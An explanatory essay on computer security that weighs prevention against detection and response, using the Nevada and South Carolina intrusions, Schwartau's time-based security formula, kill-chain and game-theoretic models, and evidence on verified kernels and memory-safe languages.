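# Prevention, detection and response in computer security: do defences mainly buy time?

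## What the claim says and where it came from

Computer security is the protection of computers, networks and data against people who would read, change, steal or disable them without permission. Practitioners commonly divide the work into prevention (stopping an attack from succeeding, for example by controlling access or patching software), detection (noticing that an attack is under way or has happened) and response (everything the defender does after that, from investigation to recovery). Many also hold that no defence keeps every attacker out, and that defences are valuable mainly because they give the defender time to find an intruder and stop the attack. The question has become more pressing now that attackers use AI and organisations give AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions through software tools, access to their own networks. The view is much older than these uses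 of AI, and an ordinary intrusion is enough to explain it.

### An intrusion in Nevada

In May 2025 an employee of the state of Nevada downloaded a system administration tool that attackers had infected with malware. StateScoop reported that the tool came from a fraudulent website that the attackers had pushed up the search results. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Hackers entered system 3 months before Nevada cyberattack, report says*, the download on 14 May installed a backdoor, a hidden means of access that connected to the attacker's machines each time a user logged on. On 26 June an anti-malware product quarantined and deleted the tool, but the backdoor remained.

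Between 16 and 24 August the intruder reached several critical servers, including the one that held the state's password vault, and took the credentials of 26 accounts. Investigators later counted more than 26,400 files the intruder had accessed. On 24 August the intruder deleted the backup volumes and released ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can sell back the key. The state did not notice the intrusion until then.

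Nevada did not pay a ransom. *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident* (Meny, 2025), the governor's announcement, reported that the state restored its services within four weeks and recovered about 90 per cent of the affected data. Outside contractors cost $1.3 million, and 50 employees worked more than 4,200 hours of overtime.

Prevention failed here on 14 May. Detection was partial on 26 June, when a program recognised one of the intruder's files, and full on 24 August, too late to save the data. Response took up the next 28 days. Response includes containment and eradication. Containment means stopping an intruder from reaching anything more, which taking the infected machine off the network in June would probably have done. Eradication means removing every foothold, stolen credential and changed setting that would let the intruder return. Deleting the tool in June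 did only a small part of this and left the important part undone, and 51 days later the intruder was inside the state's critical servers.

### The claim in its parts

Richard Bejtlich, who joined the US Air Force's computer emergency team in 1998, has probably done most to put the claim into words. Bejtlich (2013), in *The Practice of Network Security Monitoring*, argued that determined attackers will get in, but that getting in is not the same as getting what they came for. Unpacked, the argument has four parts:

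- Some attacks will get through, whatever the defender does.
- Most attacks need several steps before they do serious harm.
- Each step costs the attacker time and can leave traces.
- A defender who acts before the last step avoids most of the loss.

Few people dispute the first part when applied to a whole organisation over several years. It does not follow that every control will fail.

For the second and third parts, Bejtlich used a 2012 intrusion at South Carolina's Department of Revenue. An employee clicked a link in a malicious email on 13 August. Two weeks later the attacker logged in with that employee's stolen password, then spent another two weeks collecting more passwords, installing software and looking around. The attacker began copying the tax database on 12 September, thirty days after the email, and had sent it out by 14 September. Investigators could later date almost all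 of this, so the traces existed, but nobody in the department acted on them. The state learned of the theft on 10 October from a law-enforcement agency. Bejtlich argues that containing the attacker at any time in the first four weeks would have prevented the theft and saved at least $12 million in credit monitoring for the victims.

That example is a single slow intrusion, chosen to make a point about slowness. Bejtlich sets aside the hit-and-run offender who quickly attacks a weak database exposed to the internet. Such an attack has hardly any time between its first step and its last, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

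The fourth part of the claim is the most open to challenge. Ira Winkler, a security consultant, argues in RSA Conference's *The Security Triad* that a security programme has not failed until the adversary reaches the goal. He grants that an intruder caught halfway still costs money, because someone has to investigate and rebuild the machines, but he expects the cost to be far smaller. Investigators at Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that both Nevada and South Carolina hired, agree that stopping an intrusion while it is confined to one machine is much easier than recovering later, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). But detecting an attack in time does not guarantee stopping it. In a survey by the security vendor Sophos, most large firms hit by ransomware recalled that their firewalls had identified the attack before the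 ransomware ran, yet about half of those attacks still ended in encrypted data, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026). The survey relies on victims' recollections and leaves out firms that stopped every attack.

### Stopping an attempt and slowing it

A control can be a hard barrier or friction. A hard barrier removes a way of attacking altogether. If there is no network path between a payroll server and the internet, even a patient and skilled attacker cannot send the payroll files straight out from that server. Friction makes an attack slower or more laborious but still possible. A login code sent to an employee's phone is friction when a help desk will change the phone number for any caller who sounds convincing. Mandiant's investigators have followed one criminal group that makes such calls.

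Whether a defence stops an attack or only delays it depends on the attacker. A patch permanently closes one hole, which ends the attack if the attacker knows no other way in. An attacker who has also bought a stolen password can use that instead, so the patch only delays them.

"Defences mainly buy time" means that, over all the controls an organisation runs and all the attackers it faces, more of the benefit comes from delaying attackers than from blocking them. That can be true of a company's network as a whole even if one control, such as having no network path to the payroll system, stops them outright. The claim also depends on someone being there to use the time. If nobody is watching, delay helps only when the attacker gives up or goes elsewhere. South Carolina, for example, gained nothing from the fortnight its intruder spent looking for the right server.

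Some useful measures fall outside the distinction between stopping an intruder and slowing one down. For example, a backup that the intruder cannot reach reduces the damage.

### Vaults, committees and kill chains

Practitioners first compare computer defences to a safe. In *Testimony before the Senate Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space*, Schneier (2001) explained that manufacturers sell safes rated in minutes. A 30TL safe should resist a professional with tools for half an hour, and a 60TRTL safe should resist tools and a cutting torch for an hour. If no alarm sounds and no guard arrives within the hour, the safe is worthless. As he put it, "The safe buys you time; you have to spend it wisely." He complained that sellers of firewalls and encryption promised to prevent break-ins outright, which no maker of door locks would do.

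Two years later, in *Walls Don't Work in Cyberspace*, Schneier (2003) went further and argued that prevention is the least effective solution because it is static and passive. This claim is much stronger than the point about safes, which does not support it, because guards who arrive in ten minutes are no use if the door opens in two. Schneier was also chief technical officer of Counterpane, which sold network monitoring. His commercial interest does not make him wrong, but many of the people who say prevention is overrated have also sold detection.

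The three-part model came out of US government work in the 1990s. Winkler traces his version of it (protection, detection, reaction) to studies of information warfare for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a body of up to thirty senior executives from telecommunications and computer companies, published a civilian version in December 1997. Its *Report on the NS/EP Implications of Intrusion Detection Technology Research and Development* names four elements of network security: prevention, detection, response and mitigation, the last meaning steps that make an intrusion less harmful. Lessons from each incident feed back into all four. The committee defined prevention as measures that "preclude, deter, or handicap" a successful intrusion, so the term covers both hard barriers and friction. This confuses much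 of the later argument about whether prevention works, because the two sides often have different measures in mind.

Winn Schwartau expressed the model in terms of time in 1999. In its description of his book *Time Based Security*, the publisher criticises a "Fortress Mentality" of building ever taller walls. Schwartau's central rule is that a defence must hold out for longer than detection and response take together.

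The advisory committee also studied how organisations should divide their effort. Its task force expected to conclude that government relied too heavily on detection and needed a better balance. The evidence did not support this, and NSTAC's *Protecting Systems Task Force Report on Enhancing the Nation's Network Security Efforts* (2000) recommends no single split. Eight companies estimated their own allocations, and the share for prevention ranged from 12.5 to 90 per cent. When asked about the ideal split, companies most often said that prevention needed more resources, because they expected it to reduce the work of response later. Eight self-estimates are weak evidence, but the respondents ran large networks and did not think prevention was the least effective solution.

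*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin, divided an intrusion into seven phases. The attacker researches the target, builds a malicious payload, delivers it, triggers it through a software flaw or a deceived user, installs a backdoor, opens a channel to a controlling server, and only then goes after the data. The paper called this sequence a kill chain, after the US military's term for the steps in attacking a target, where stopping any one step interrupts the whole attack.

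For each phase they listed what a defender can do, under headings taken from military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy. "Deny" roughly corresponds to a hard barrier and "degrade" to friction. For example, a patch denies the exploitation phase altogether, while a tarpit, a service that deliberately answers slowly, degrades the channel to the attacker's server.

In the attack chain model of Hutchins and colleagues, one mitigation anywhere in the chain defeats the attempt, and the defender learns more each time an attacker returns with the same tools. This is a little different from the argument for buying time that many people take from the model. Their example is a campaign of three attempts. In December the defenders block the delivery of a malicious file and find a previously unknown exploit in it. In March the attacker returns with the same exploit packaged differently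 and gets past the measures that worked in December, but a mitigation elsewhere in the chain still holds. By June the defenders are covered from the second phase to the sixth. The time that matters here is the months between attempts, when the defenders learn. Hutchins and colleagues also criticised conventional incident response for starting only after a compromise, and their model supports early blocking at least as much as late detection.

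Lockheed Martin had a chance to use it against a real intruder around May or June 2011, when its staff found someone logging in with valid credentials. Steve Adegbite, the company's director of cybersecurity, recalled in Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) that his team almost missed the intruder, whom they at first took for a new colleague.

### Assume breach and zero trust

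In the preface to his earlier book, *The Tao of Network Security Monitoring* (2004), Bejtlich summed up his attitude as "prevention eventually fails" and asked readers to accept that someone would compromise their organisation. Security engineers now call the resulting design principle "assume breach", which means building a system on the premise that an intruder is already inside or will get in. Jason Maynard, a field chief technology officer at Cisco, which sells many security controls, gives a recent version. He tells defenders to suppose that each control will fail and to plan the next one accordingly, since every added layer "buys time and raises the cost for the attacker". His example is the login, where firms started with a password, then added a second factor, then a check that the user's device is nearby, and finally outside verification of identity.

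Zero trust applies the same premise to access. Older corporate networks controlled access mainly at the edge, so a machine already inside could talk to most of the others. The telecommunications committee's task force heard as early as 2000 that defending such a perimeter no longer made sense, because contractors, suppliers and customers all had access from different directions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology set out the alternative in its Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). Under zero trust, the system does not trust a user or device for being on the internal network. It decides on each request for a resource separately, based on the user's identity, the device's condition and the organisation's policy, and grants only the access the task needs.

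Zero trust is mostly prevention, although people often present it as an admission that prevention has failed. It moves access checks from the edge of the network to each resource inside it. When the system refuses a request, that attempt ends. An intruder with a valid account gets whatever that account is allowed to access, and has to steal another to go further. How far zero trust stops intruders rather than only slowing them therefore depends on how easily they can steal the next account. In Nevada, an intruder took the credentials for 26 accounts from one password vault.

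### The case for removing weaknesses at the source

The opposing view is that organisations should spend their money on removing weaknesses before anyone can use them. Removing a flaw stops every attacker from using it, at any hour and however fast they work. Friction buys less time when attackers speed up, and the defender has to keep paying people to make use of that time. On this view, a large detection team is partly a sign that the organisation is paying, year after year, to watch flaws that a designer could have removed once.

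In *Hawke vs the Machine* (2007), a post on his TaoSecurity blog, Bejtlich himself argued that tools which raise alerts can never keep up with the variety of a real network, and that the only solutions that truly work are those that eliminate whole classes of vulnerability. This is consistent with "prevention eventually fails", because someone can think that elimination is the best remedy and still expect that nobody will manage enough of it.

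A rule that let Nevada's state computers run only approved programs would have blocked the malware an employee downloaded on 14 May, unless somebody had approved it, and there would have been no backdoor to find in June. This weakens the usual objection that the classes of weakness a designer can eliminate are mostly software flaws, while the intruder at Lockheed Martin had working credentials and the Nevada employee installed the malware without any software flaw.

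## The timing model and what follows from it

Physical security engineers were calculating delays years before anyone did so for networks. They estimate how many minutes a door or wall will delay an intruder and compare that with how long the guards take to arrive. The same comparison works, up to a point, for computer intrusions, and we can use it to tell whether a delay is useful.

### Safes, fences and guards

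The minutes in a safe's rating, which Schneier used as his comparison, come from a test. UL (2009), the American company behind the standard, lists classes of burglary-resistant safes from TL-15, which resists tools, to TXTL-60X6, which resists tools, torches and explosives. Testers attack only the door and front face for the basic classes, but also attack the body for classes marked X6. The number is a net working time, which runs only while a tool is touching the safe, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, so a burglar who stops to change a drill bit or listen for footsteps will need longer. A buyer of a TL-30 safe can therefore plan on at least thirty minutes of resistance, but only against tools of the kind tested and attacks from the front.

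*MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook on designing secure buildings, describes a "time race" between intruder and guards that begins when the first sensor goes off. Barriers are meant to add to the intruder's time after that moment, because an undetected intruder can eventually get through any barrier. The designer adds up the time needed to break each barrier and to move between them, starting from the first point of detection, and aims for a total that matches the guards' response time. A perimeter fence without a sensor adds nothing to that total. Betts (1990), in *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, gave security managers the same rule for each layer of a building, and added that a layer holds an intruder no longer than its weakest part does.

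A later US military guide, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), gives a numerical example. The intruder climbs a fence in 8 to 10 seconds, crosses open ground, spends one or two minutes on an outer door and two to four on a hardened inner one, then needs three minutes inside to do the damage. The total is 8 minutes 39 seconds. Guards who take five minutes to arrive will be in time if the fence has a sensor. With the same barriers but only a motion detector in the last room, they have three minutes and will arrive too late.

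An alarm also has to reach a person who judges it to be real. Sandia National Laboratories' *Critical Components of the Physical Protection System (PPS)* (2013), a course for people who protect nuclear material, states the rule on a slide: "An alarm without assessment is not detection." The time an alarm spends waiting for someone to look at it uses up part of the delay the barriers provide.

### Schwartau's inequality

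Winn Schwartau carried this reasoning over to computer networks. Schwartau, in *Time-Based Security Fundamentals*, dates the idea to an evening in a Warsaw bar in 1996, and he published it in a journal article, *Time-based security explained* (1998), and then in his book of 1999. In symbols, his rule is that a system is secure if

P > D + R

where P is the protection time, for which the defence holds the attacker back from the goal, D is the detection time, from the start of the attack to the moment the defender notices it, and R is the response time, from noticing the attack to stopping it. (Schwartau calls R reaction.) Subtracting D from both sides gives P − D > R, so the time left after the alarm must be longer than the response. This is the military handbook's rule in other letters.

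Schwartau then set P to zero. He argued that a network's owner seldom knows how long the defences would hold against a new attack, so the cautious assumption is that they would not hold at all. The exposure time, during which an intruder can act freely in the system, is then E = D + R. His example is a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window. The window would not stop anyone with a hammer, the alarm goes off within a second, and the robbers allow themselves two minutes before the police arrive. The shop is therefore exposed for 121 seconds, and the owner has to ask how much a thief could take in that time.

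Schwartau imagined a network whose intrusion detection system recognises any known attack in 10 seconds. Notifying someone takes 2 minutes, getting that person to a keyboard takes 5 and fixing the problem takes 2, for a total of 9 minutes 10 seconds. He admitted that these figures were generous to his audiences, and that in some cases notification alone took 64 hours.

Setting P to zero leaves detection and response as the only terms in the formula, so the case for spending on them follows from that assumption. Schwartau wrote in Times Higher Education that faster detection and reaction would let defenders rely less on protection, which they cannot measure. That is reasonable advice for someone who has no idea what P is, but the lack of a measurement does not make P zero. If the defences hold for some time, but not long enough, the same reasoning gives an exposure of D + R − P, so adding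 a minute to P reduces exposure as much as taking a minute off D or R. The choice between them then depends on what each costs.

A hard barrier fits the inequality too: against an attacker who needs the path it removes, P is infinite.

### The critical detection point

The inequality treats an attack as a single block of time and assumes that the defender will notice it. *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) drops both simplifications. It divides the intruder's route into steps, each with a delay and a chance of detection, and scores the defence by "timely detection", the chance of noticing the intruder while there is still enough time to respond. The last place on the route where that is possible is the critical detection point. The manual rejects total delay as a score because guards have no reason to come without an alarm, and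 rejects the total chance of detection because it includes alarms that come too late for a response.

In a hypothetical intrusion, an attacker logs in with a stolen password, explores the network, obtains an administrator's password and copies a database. Each step may set off an alarm as it begins.

| Step | Length (minutes) | Chance of detection | Minutes left after an alarm | Minutes left, attacker five times faster |
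|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log in | 20 | 0.3 | 150 | 30 |
| 2. Explore | 30 | 0.5 | 130 | 26 |
| 3. Obtain administrator's password | 60 | 0.6 | 100 | 20 |
| 4. Copy database | 40 | 0.8 | 40 | 8 |

Suppose the defender needs 60 minutes to respond. An alarm at step 1, 2 or 3 comes in time, but an alarm at step 4 does not. If the alarms are independent, the probability that the attacker triggers none of the first three is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14, so the chance of interrupting the attack is 0.86. The critical detection point is 90 minutes into the attack, two-thirds of the way through step 3, when 60 minutes remain.

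The alarm at step 4 is the best of them, but it comes too late to help stop the attack. It raises the chance that the defender notices the attack at some point to 0.97, so a company that used that figure to measure its success would overestimate it. To make the last alarm useful, the defender could add 30 minutes of delay to step 4, perhaps by limiting how fast anyone can copy from the database. An alarm there would then leave 70 minutes to respond, and the chance of interruption would rise to 0.97. Adding the same 30 minutes to step 1 would not change that chance. If every alarm waits 45 minutes in a queue before an analyst reads it, the response takes 105 minutes, step 3's alarm also comes too late, and the chance of interruption falls to 0.65.

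If the attacker works five times faster, the whole intrusion takes 30 minutes. The response still takes 60, so the chance of interrupting the attack drops from 0.86 to zero. Better sensors cannot help, because even certain detection in the first second would leave only 30 minutes to respond. A 10-minute response restores the chance to 0.86, but the gains come in jumps. Cutting the response from 60 minutes to 35 achieves nothing, cutting it to 25 raises the chance to 0.65, and any response under 20 minutes gives the full 0.86.

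In this example, friction becomes less valuable as attackers get faster, and a hard barrier becomes more valuable. Suppose half of all attackers cannot get past step 2 because the path they would need does not exist. With a 60-minute response, this barrier cuts the share of slow attackers who succeed from 14 per cent to 7, and the share of fast attackers who succeed from 100 per cent to 50. The barrier stops more of the fast attackers because the delays, which gave defenders time to stop most of the slow ones, are too short to stop any fast ones.

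Intruders adapt, and Whitehead and colleagues assume they do so in the worst way for the defender. The intruder avoids notice until the critical detection point, however long that takes, and then hurries. If patience halves the chance of detection at each of the first three steps, the chance of detecting the intruder in time falls from 0.86 to 0.55. A faster response moves the critical detection point later, so the intruder has to stay careful for longer.

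Most sites have several routes in, and the attacker picks one. Whitehead and colleagues therefore judge a site by its critical path, the route with the lowest chance of interruption. They also assign a separate probability to the guards winning, since guards who arrive in time may still lose.

### When nobody sees the takeover

The discussion so far has covered a single attack with a beginning and an end, but some intruders return as soon as the defender removes them, and some stay unnoticed for months. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) models this as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password, a secret key or a whole server. Either player can move at any time to seize the resource, and the move succeeds immediately. For the defender, a move might be changing a password or rebuilding a server from a clean copy. Players find out who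 held the resource only when they move. Each move takes a fixed amount off the player's score, so each player tries to hold the resource for as much of the time as possible with as few moves as possible.

A defender can win this game without any protection time or alarm. Suppose a takeover costs the attacker as much as ten days of control are worth. If the defender resets the system every nine days, even an attacker who strikes immediately after each reset makes a loss, so a rational attacker gives up. If each reset costs the defender one day's worth of control, the defender gives up a ninth of the system's value and keeps the rest, but if it costs nine days' worth, the defender keeps nothing. Van Dijk and colleagues prove more generally that frequent resets can drive the attacker out, but benefit the defender only if they cost much less than takeovers. When both sides have the same cost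 per move and move at regular intervals, each controls the system half the time and the cost of moving cancels the whole gain.

The best schedule for resets depends on what the attacker can observe. If the attacker learns nothing during play, regular resets from a random starting point work better than resets at random intervals with the same average. An attacker who can see when the last reset happened will attack right after it, so a rule that passwords change every 90 days helps such an attacker. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can remove this advantage by drawing the intervals between resets from an exponential distribution, so that the time since the last reset doesn't help predict the next one. The attacker can then do no better than attack at regular intervals, as an attacker who couldn't observe the resets would.

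They advise designers to assume repeated total compromise, to make resets easy and frequent, and to monitor, because any information about the other player improves the timing of moves. All of this depends on the reset being complete. In Nevada, deleting the infected tool in June would not have counted as a move in this game, because the backdoor remained and the intruder never lost control.

*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) puts Schwartau's three times into a similar game. The attacker attacks at fixed intervals, and each attack needs a protection time p to succeed. The defender also checks the system at fixed intervals, but a check detects only an attack that has already succeeded, not one still in progress. The check takes a detection time d to reveal the attack, and restoring the system takes a reaction time r.

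Writing t_A for the interval between attacks and t_D for the interval between checks, they found that the defender's share of time in control is

1 − (t_D/2 + d + r) / t_A

when checks are much more frequent than attacks, and

(t_A/2 + p) / t_D

when checks are much rarer. In between, all three times matter. Take p = 3 days, d = 10 and r = 1. With an attack every 100 days and a check every 20, the defender is in control 79 per cent of the time. Halving the detection time raises that to 84 per cent, while doubling the protection time leaves it at 79. With an attack every 20 days and a check every 100, the defender is in control 13 per cent of the time. Doubling the protection time now raises the share to 16 per cent, and halving the detection time does nothing. Farhang and Grossklags conclude that a defender who checks often should work on detection and reaction, and one who checks rarely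 should invest only in protection.

The advice for frequent checkers depends on the assumption that the defender cannot see an attack in progress, which Farhang and Grossklags themselves call pessimistic. Under that assumption, protection time drops out of the formula for frequent checkers because a stronger defence postpones the attacker's success without shortening the stay that follows. On average, half a checking interval still passes before the next check. But the usual argument for friction is that a struggling attacker gives the defender something to notice, so their result does not count against friction where the defender watches for failed attempts. Protection time also matters indirectly, since a longer p makes the attacker attack less often in their numerical examples.

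In the model, the best interval between checks against a slow attacker is the square root of 2 × c × t_A, where t_A is the number of days between attacks and a check costs as much as c days of control are worth. This holds if the result falls within the range where the first formula applies. If an attack comes every 200 days and a check costs as much as one day of control is worth, the defender should check every 20 days.

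They also computed one equilibrium, a pair of timetables that supposedly neither side would want to change, in which the attacker strikes every 14.9 units of time and the defender checks every 28.9. It is not a good guide to practice, because by their own formulas the defender holds the system about 36 per cent of the time but spends 52 per cent of the value of holding it all the time on checks and resets. The defender would lose less by never checking at all, an option they left out of the comparison.

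### Applying the model to software

A safe tester can buy the tools that burglars use, but a software tester can't test against flaws that no one has found yet. Schwartau added more ordinary reasons why P is hard to measure for a network. Staff misconfigure controls, or switch them off for maintenance and forget to switch them back on, and a test shows only how strong the network was at the time. Protection time for software also depends on what the attacker knows. The same login page may hold off one attacker for months, but hold off another who has bought an exploit for an unpublished flaw for less than a second.

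How much an unknown flaw matters depends on what it lets the attacker skip. In the invented intrusion, with a slow attacker and a 60-minute response, a flaw that removes step 1 and its alarm lowers the chance of interruption from 0.86 to 0.80. If the flaw gives direct access to the database, only step 4 is left and the chance is zero. So P can be zero at one layer without being zero for the whole route, which Schwartau's simplification obscures. Because a flaw may let the attacker skip the earlier steps, there is also good reason to put some delay close to the data worth stealing.

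Records of real breaches do little to fill the gap. Farhang and Grossklags searched the VERIS Community Database of 5,856 publicly disclosed breaches and found 1,795 that involved hacking or malware. Of these, 150 had an exact time to discovery and five had an exact time until data left the victim's network. Those five times range from two days to two months and are measured from the first compromise, not from the start of the attack. Many of the people who filed reports also seem to have interpreted the containment time field differently from its definition. Even if the fields were complete, the database would be a biased source for P, because it leaves out every attack that a defence held off for long enough.

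The kind of loss also matters. When Whitehead and colleagues analyse theft, they count the way out as well as the way in, because a burglar has to carry the jewels out. For sabotage they count only the way in. Data theft is closer to sabotage, because once the copy has left the network there is nothing to intercept. The damage is also not proportional to exposure time. An intruder who copies a customer database in the first minute has already done most of the harm, so cutting the exposure from nine minutes to five prevents very little of it. This weakness is worse in the two games, which measure loss by the share of time the attacker is in control. That measure suits a hijacked server sending spam much better than a stolen file. Schwartau accepted that his method does not apply equally to secrecy, to the integrity of data and to keeping a service running, and said that defenders should measure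 each separately.

Finally, P, D and R all vary from one attack to the next, while the inequality and the game of Farhang and Grossklags treat each as a single number. Suppose detection and response together always take 40 minutes and the defence holds for 60 minutes on average. These figures satisfy the inequality, but if the defence holds for 5 minutes in half the attacks and 115 in the other half, half the attacks succeed. Averages can also make a team look less effective than it is. A team that deals with nine attacks out of ten in 10 minutes, and with the tenth after a 64-hour weekend, takes about six and a half hours on average. If the defence holds for one hour, the team still stops 90 per cent of attacks. In the breach database the average time to discovery was 198 days, but defenders had found 72 per cent of the intrusions sooner than that, and the longest had lasted six years. A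 defender needs to know how often P exceeds D + R, which can't be worked out from the three averages alone.

The attacker can also partly choose which end of the range applies. Farhang and Grossklags describe a hijacking on 17 February 2014 that was detected immediately, because the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight told ground control that he had taken the plane and was heading for Geneva. The plane landed at 6.02 a.m. without an escort from the Swiss Air Force, which did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

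## How far prevention can go

Under the timing model, a hard barrier is preferable wherever one is possible. Sceptics reply that prevention never covers everything, because an attacker needs only one unblocked path, no program can recognise all malicious programs, someone can always misuse a valid account, and attackers use flaws before a patch exists. Only the claim about recognising malicious programs is a theorem, and it limits prevention less than people usually suppose.

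### One open path

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson put numbers on the argument about paths. Suppose a large operating system has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. Anderson says a defender who tests for 10 million hours a year will find 100,000 bugs in the first year, and so will have a 10 per cent chance of having found the attacker's. His assumptions actually give 10,000 bugs and a 1 per cent chance, which strengthens his case. He concludes that even an attacker of very moderate means can break anything large and complex.

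The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) adds the defender's layers to the calculation:

P(breach) = 1 − ∏ over paths (1 − ∏ over layers b)

If a path has three layers and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting past each one, the chance of getting through the whole path is 0.1 per cent. With 100 such paths, the chance that at least one works is 9.5 per cent. The Alliance, an industry body, offers these figures as illustrations, not measurements.

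The formula is correct if the paths and layers are independent, but what it implies for defence depends on the network. If all 100 paths also have to pass through one shared layer with the same 10 per cent chance of failing, such as a login check in front of the whole system, the chance of a breach falls to about 1 per cent. Closing half the paths instead would reduce it only to about 5 per cent. Shared parts can also help the attacker. If a single stolen administrator password opens all three layers of a path, that path alone gives the attacker a 10 per cent chance of getting in.

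The calculation also assumes that the attacker can try all 100 paths without being noticed. Alex Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects that defenders win whenever breaking in costs more than it yields, and that with monitoring, the attacker must be perfect too. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, had similarly argued that the defender needs to notice only one sign of an intrusion to start a response. If each failed attempt carries a 2 per cent chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good, the chance of a breach falls from 9.5 per cent to 4.2 per cent.

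### What Cohen proved

Fred Cohen, one of the first people to study computer viruses formally, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself into them. Cohen (1984, *Cure of Computer Viruses*) showed that no program can always correctly determine whether another program is a virus.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a program D can correctly determine whether any given program is a virus. An attacker can then write a new program that runs D on itself. If D returns "virus", the new program does nothing, so it is not a virus. If D returns "not a virus", the new program infects other files, so it is one. D is wrong either way, so no such D can exist, however fast the computer or skilled the programmer.

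The theorem applies only to a D that has to be right about every program. Cohen pointed out that a suitable test can detect any particular virus, and that a defender might accept some false alarms and some misses to catch most viruses. A list of approved programs, which would probably have protected Nevada, does not need D, though it also blocks many harmless programs.

The theorem is also an odd argument for detection over prevention, because Cohen proved that perfect detection is impossible. The journal version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), works out when a virus cannot spread. A virus can spread only if users share information, can pass on what they receive, and have computers that can treat received data as a program. Without sharing, an infection stays where it started, and a system whose programs nobody can change cannot become infected. Military compartments, which restrict people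 to the information they need for their duties, keep an infection inside one compartment until someone has access to two at once. On Cohen's account, perfect prevention is possible, but the only provably safe policy is isolation, which is unacceptable to anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work.

### Valid accounts and unpublished flaws

The argument from valid accounts is that an access check establishes that an account may open a file, but not why someone is opening it. The Cloud Security Alliance compares two hypothetical routes to a company's production data. A direct attack on the database has to get past patched software, a divided network and encryption, and succeeds once in a billion attempts. The other route begins with a malicious email to a developer. The attacker has a 1 per cent chance of getting past the email filter, a 5 per cent chance of getting past the protection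 on the developer's computer, and a 90 per cent chance that the passwords saved in the browser will work. The combined chance is 0.045 per cent, so almost all the risk comes from the developer's computer, and further work on the database would be wasted.

Prevention can still do a lot about that second route. If the login also required a device the thief does not have, and this cut the last chance from 90 per cent to 1 per cent, the route would be ninety times less likely to succeed. A dishonest employee is harder to stop, because the employee has the device too. The defender can limit what one account may do, or require a second person to approve a large export, but someone must still have enough access to do the work.

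Attackers exploit some flaws before they are published. The security firm VulnCheck recorded nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. For 23 per cent of them, the earliest evidence of an attack dates from the day of publication or before, down from 29 per cent in 2025. Waiting for the announcement and then patching cannot prevent such attacks. Patching requires someone to know about the flaw, but other kinds of prevention do not. Blocking network access to a system, for example, works just as well against flaws that nobody has found.

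### Proving a kernel correct

Anderson saw two possible exceptions to his argument. A single fix might remove many flaws at once, as a new compiler might remove a whole class of memory errors. Or the security-critical part of a system might be small enough for people to find every bug in it. He doubted that the market would produce such a small core, because it would make application developers' work harder.

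In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed a proof that the code of seL4 does exactly what its specification requires. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. It had about 8,700 lines of C code, compared with the 35 million lines Anderson gave for Windows 2000. The proof took about 20 person-years, and a computer checked each step. Under the proof's assumptions, those lines contain no coding errors for an attacker to find, however long they search.

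DARPA, the US military's research agency, later paid for trials of seL4 on Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter. The engineers gave a team of professional attackers full control of the part of the onboard computer that ran the camera, but the attackers did not get from there to the flight controls. One team's failure is weak evidence, because another team might have succeeded. The proof is a better reason for confidence, and the trial showed that engineers could build a working aircraft around seL4.

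The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hand-written machine-level code and the hardware were all correct. It did not cover timing, so it did not rule out attacks like Spectre, published in January 2018, which works out another program's secrets from the timing of ordinary processors. The proof also covers only the kernel, so it does not prevent someone from tricking a mail program running on seL4 into sending out a file the program is allowed to send.

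### Memory-safe languages

Many serious flaws are memory-safety flaws, which let an attacker make a program read or write memory it should not touch. In C and C++, the programmer must prevent these flaws, whereas the compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects most code that could cause them. Google began writing new Android code in Rust while leaving most of the old code alone. Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android*, by Google's Jeff Vander Stoep (2025), reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. The usual share across the industry is about 70 per cent.

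By then, Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and had fixed it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for Android's C and C++. One flaw is a tiny sample, so if such flaws turn up at random, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million lines, which would still be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The comparison probably makes Rust look slightly safer than it is, since people have had less time to search the newer code.

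Rust's guarantee does not fully cover the roughly 4 per cent of Android's Rust code that programmers have marked "unsafe", where they take over some of the checking themselves. The near miss came from such code, in software for decoding images. On phones with Android's default memory allocator, the flaw would have caused a crash and given the attacker nothing. Vander Stoep also found that programmers had to withdraw medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and that reviews took about 25 per cent less time. Google is reporting on its own project, but if the figures are right, this kind of prevention saves money even without counting the attacks it prevents.

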